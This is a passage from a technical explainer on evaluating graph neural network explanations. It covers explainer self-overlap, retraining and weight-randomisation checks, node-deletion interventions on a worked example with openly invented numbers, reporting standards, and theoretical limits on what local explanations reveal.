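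Retraining shows whether the overlap depends on one particular network. In the example with two houses, a new training run might produce a model that selects the second house. If the explainer's choice changes whenever the model's does, both may reflect a real difference between the networks. If only the partition changes, either the explainer is insensitive or the partition varies for reasons unrelated to the evidence. Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov's random-graph study showed that the effects of a new model seed and a new explainer seed can't be distinguished unless one changes the seeds separately.

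This check has little power for some explainers. In the table, GNNExplainer's explanations of one network agreed with each other hardly more than its explanations of different architectures did. Its variation was large enough to hide most differences between the networks. By contrast, RCExplainer's overlap on Proteins fell from 0.88 to 0.40 when the architecture changed, so its explanations depended on the network.

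The opposite check is the weight randomisation described earlier, which destroys what the model has learned. Adebayo and colleagues introduced two versions of it in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). One randomises the weights cumulatively until no trained weights are left, and the other randomises one layer at a time and leaves the rest as trained.

A drop in overlap after randomisation is harder to interpret than no change. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) points out that a noisy explainer can do well on this test because its maps would change anyway. A second GNNExplainer map of the trained network is therefore needed to show how much the maps vary between runs, and only a larger change after randomisation counts as sensitivity to the weights. The paper also shows that randomising the upper layers leaves some of a network's activity largely intact,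 so good explanations may stay somewhat similar to the originals.

The architecture can also preserve similarity. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) had to adapt the test for a GNN that forecasts weather, because the model directly connects a location's conditions six hours earlier to its forecast. That connection would still carry information after the weights were randomised, and an explanation could correctly highlight it.

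### From a score of 0.43 to a conclusion

In the original example with one house, the selected block was nodes 1 to 5, and the explainer's top five were nodes 1, 2, 3, 9 and 13. Both sets have five nodes, so a difference in size doesn't explain the score of 0.43. All the experimental results below are invented to show how the checks work together.

The analyst first runs the explainer ten times on the same model. Nodes 1, 2, 3 and 13 are in the top five every time. The remaining place goes to node 9 in four runs, node 7 in three and node 10 in three. The average self-overlap is 0.76, well above 0.43, so noise can explain the changing fifth node but not the whole disagreement.

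Next, the analyst deletes the shared nodes, the partition-only nodes and the explainer-only nodes separately, and reruns the whole model, including the extractor.

| Change to the graph | Probability of "house" (invented) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.96 |
| Delete shared nodes 1, 2 and 3 | 0.11 |
| Delete partition-only nodes 4 and 5 | 0.64 |
| Delete explainer-only nodes 9 and 13 | 0.65 |
| Delete nodes 4, 5, 9 and 13 | 0.63 |
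| Delete only node 4 | 0.65 |
| Delete only node 5 | 0.95 |
| Delete only node 9 | 0.95 |
| Delete only node 13 | 0.66 |
| Keep node 13 but block its message to node 4 | 0.66 |
| Delete two other tree nodes (average) | 0.95 |

The shared nodes have by far the largest effect. Corner 4 and leaf 13 also matter, though each appears in only one explanation. Deleting both groups of unshared nodes has hardly more effect than deleting one, and the interaction is $0.96-0.64-0.65+0.63=0.30$, so the model uses these nodes jointly. Blocking the message from leaf 13 to corner 4 has the same effect as deleting the leaf, which shows that the leaf's information enters the house through that corner.

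Suppose that deleting any one of nodes 1, 2 and 3 also lowers the probability below 0.5, and that nodes 1, 2, 3, 4 and 13 alone give "house" a probability of 0.94. Those five nodes then explain the prediction well. Each explanation contains four of them, so each has a Jaccard score of 0.67 with this set, even though the two explanations score only 0.43 with each other. The partition left out the leaf because it showed where the information ended up. The explainer left out the corner and instead included a node that has almost no effect.

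In five retrained models, both explanations always include the triangle, but leaf 13 matters in only one of the models. The models therefore repeatedly rely on the triangle for this label, while the reliance on the leaf is mostly specific to the first model. Across twenty randomisations of the weights, the average overlap falls to 0.17, close to the chance level of 0.15, so the graph's structure alone doesn't explain the original score.

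If deleting the shared nodes had left the probability at 0.95, the analyst would have drawn a very different conclusion from the same Jaccard score. They would have had to look for redundant evidence, or for a shared bias that made both methods select nodes the model didn't need.

### What a report should contain

A reader can interpret a partial overlap only if the report includes:

- **The object explained:** which trained network and label, whether the explainer covered the extractor, and how the researchers chose the block.
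- **The sets:** their sizes, the cutoff, and any rule for turning edge scores into node scores.
- **The overlap:** the Jaccard score, both containment scores, the highest possible score for those sizes and the chance level, with the spread over graphs as well as the average.
- **The explainer's self-overlap:** measured on a fixed network with the same cutoff, and with the number of runs.
- **The interventions:** the effect of changing the shared and unshared nodes, separately and together, compared with changing random nodes of similar number and position.
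- **The controls:** what happened after retraining and after randomising the weights.

The interventions should include replacements as well as deletions where possible, since a deletion can change the answer just by producing a graph unlike those the model was trained on. If the researchers skipped a check, the report should treat the cause it tests for as unresolved. For example, without repeated runs of the explainer, nobody can tell whether 0.43 is a poor match or the best that explainer can achieve.

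### What no overlap score can settle

Even a complete report concerns particular predictions, and people often want to know what the model would do on other inputs. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) studies when an explanation of one prediction can help with this. Suppose a user knows only a model's prediction for one input and the class the model belongs to, such as decision trees of any depth. Many models in that class would fit what the user knows. The paper calls an explanation informative if it narrows down how those models could behave on a random sample of other inputs.

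For tabular data, they prove that many popular explanations fail this test when the class is rich enough. A gradient is uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, because a function with that gradient at the input can still behave differently a short distance away. It becomes informative if the gradient can't change too quickly. SHAP values are uninformative for trees of unlimited depth but become informative when the depth is limited. For the rich classes, explanations remain uninformative even when collected for any finite number of inputs.

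One of their results also shows a limit to what we can learn from exact contributions. For models that add up a separate function of each feature, SHAP recovers each feature's contribution correctly, minus its average. But if those functions can be trees of unlimited depth, the SHAP values are uninformative, so an explanation can be exactly right about one prediction without determining the others.

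A Jaccard score is calculated from two explanations, so it can't rule out any model that the explanations leave possible. For example, one of the two classifiers from Azzolin and colleagues described earlier tests for any edge, and the other tests for isolated nodes. A reader couldn't distinguish the two models even with their smallest sufficient explanations for every graph on which they agree.

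Günther and colleagues also identify explanations that remain informative for complex models. One is a rule that guarantees the same label for every input that satisfies it. Another is the closest input with a different label, because everything closer must have the original label. The theorems don't cover graphs, but both ideas carry over to the 20-node example. If the house guarantees the model's answer regardless of which of the other 15 edges are present, we know the answer for 32,768 graphs. If changing the answer requires deleting at least three of the 21 edges, we know the answer for the original graph and all 231 graphs with one or two edges missing. A Jaccard score of 1 between the partition and the saliency map wouldn't establish the answer for any graph except the original.
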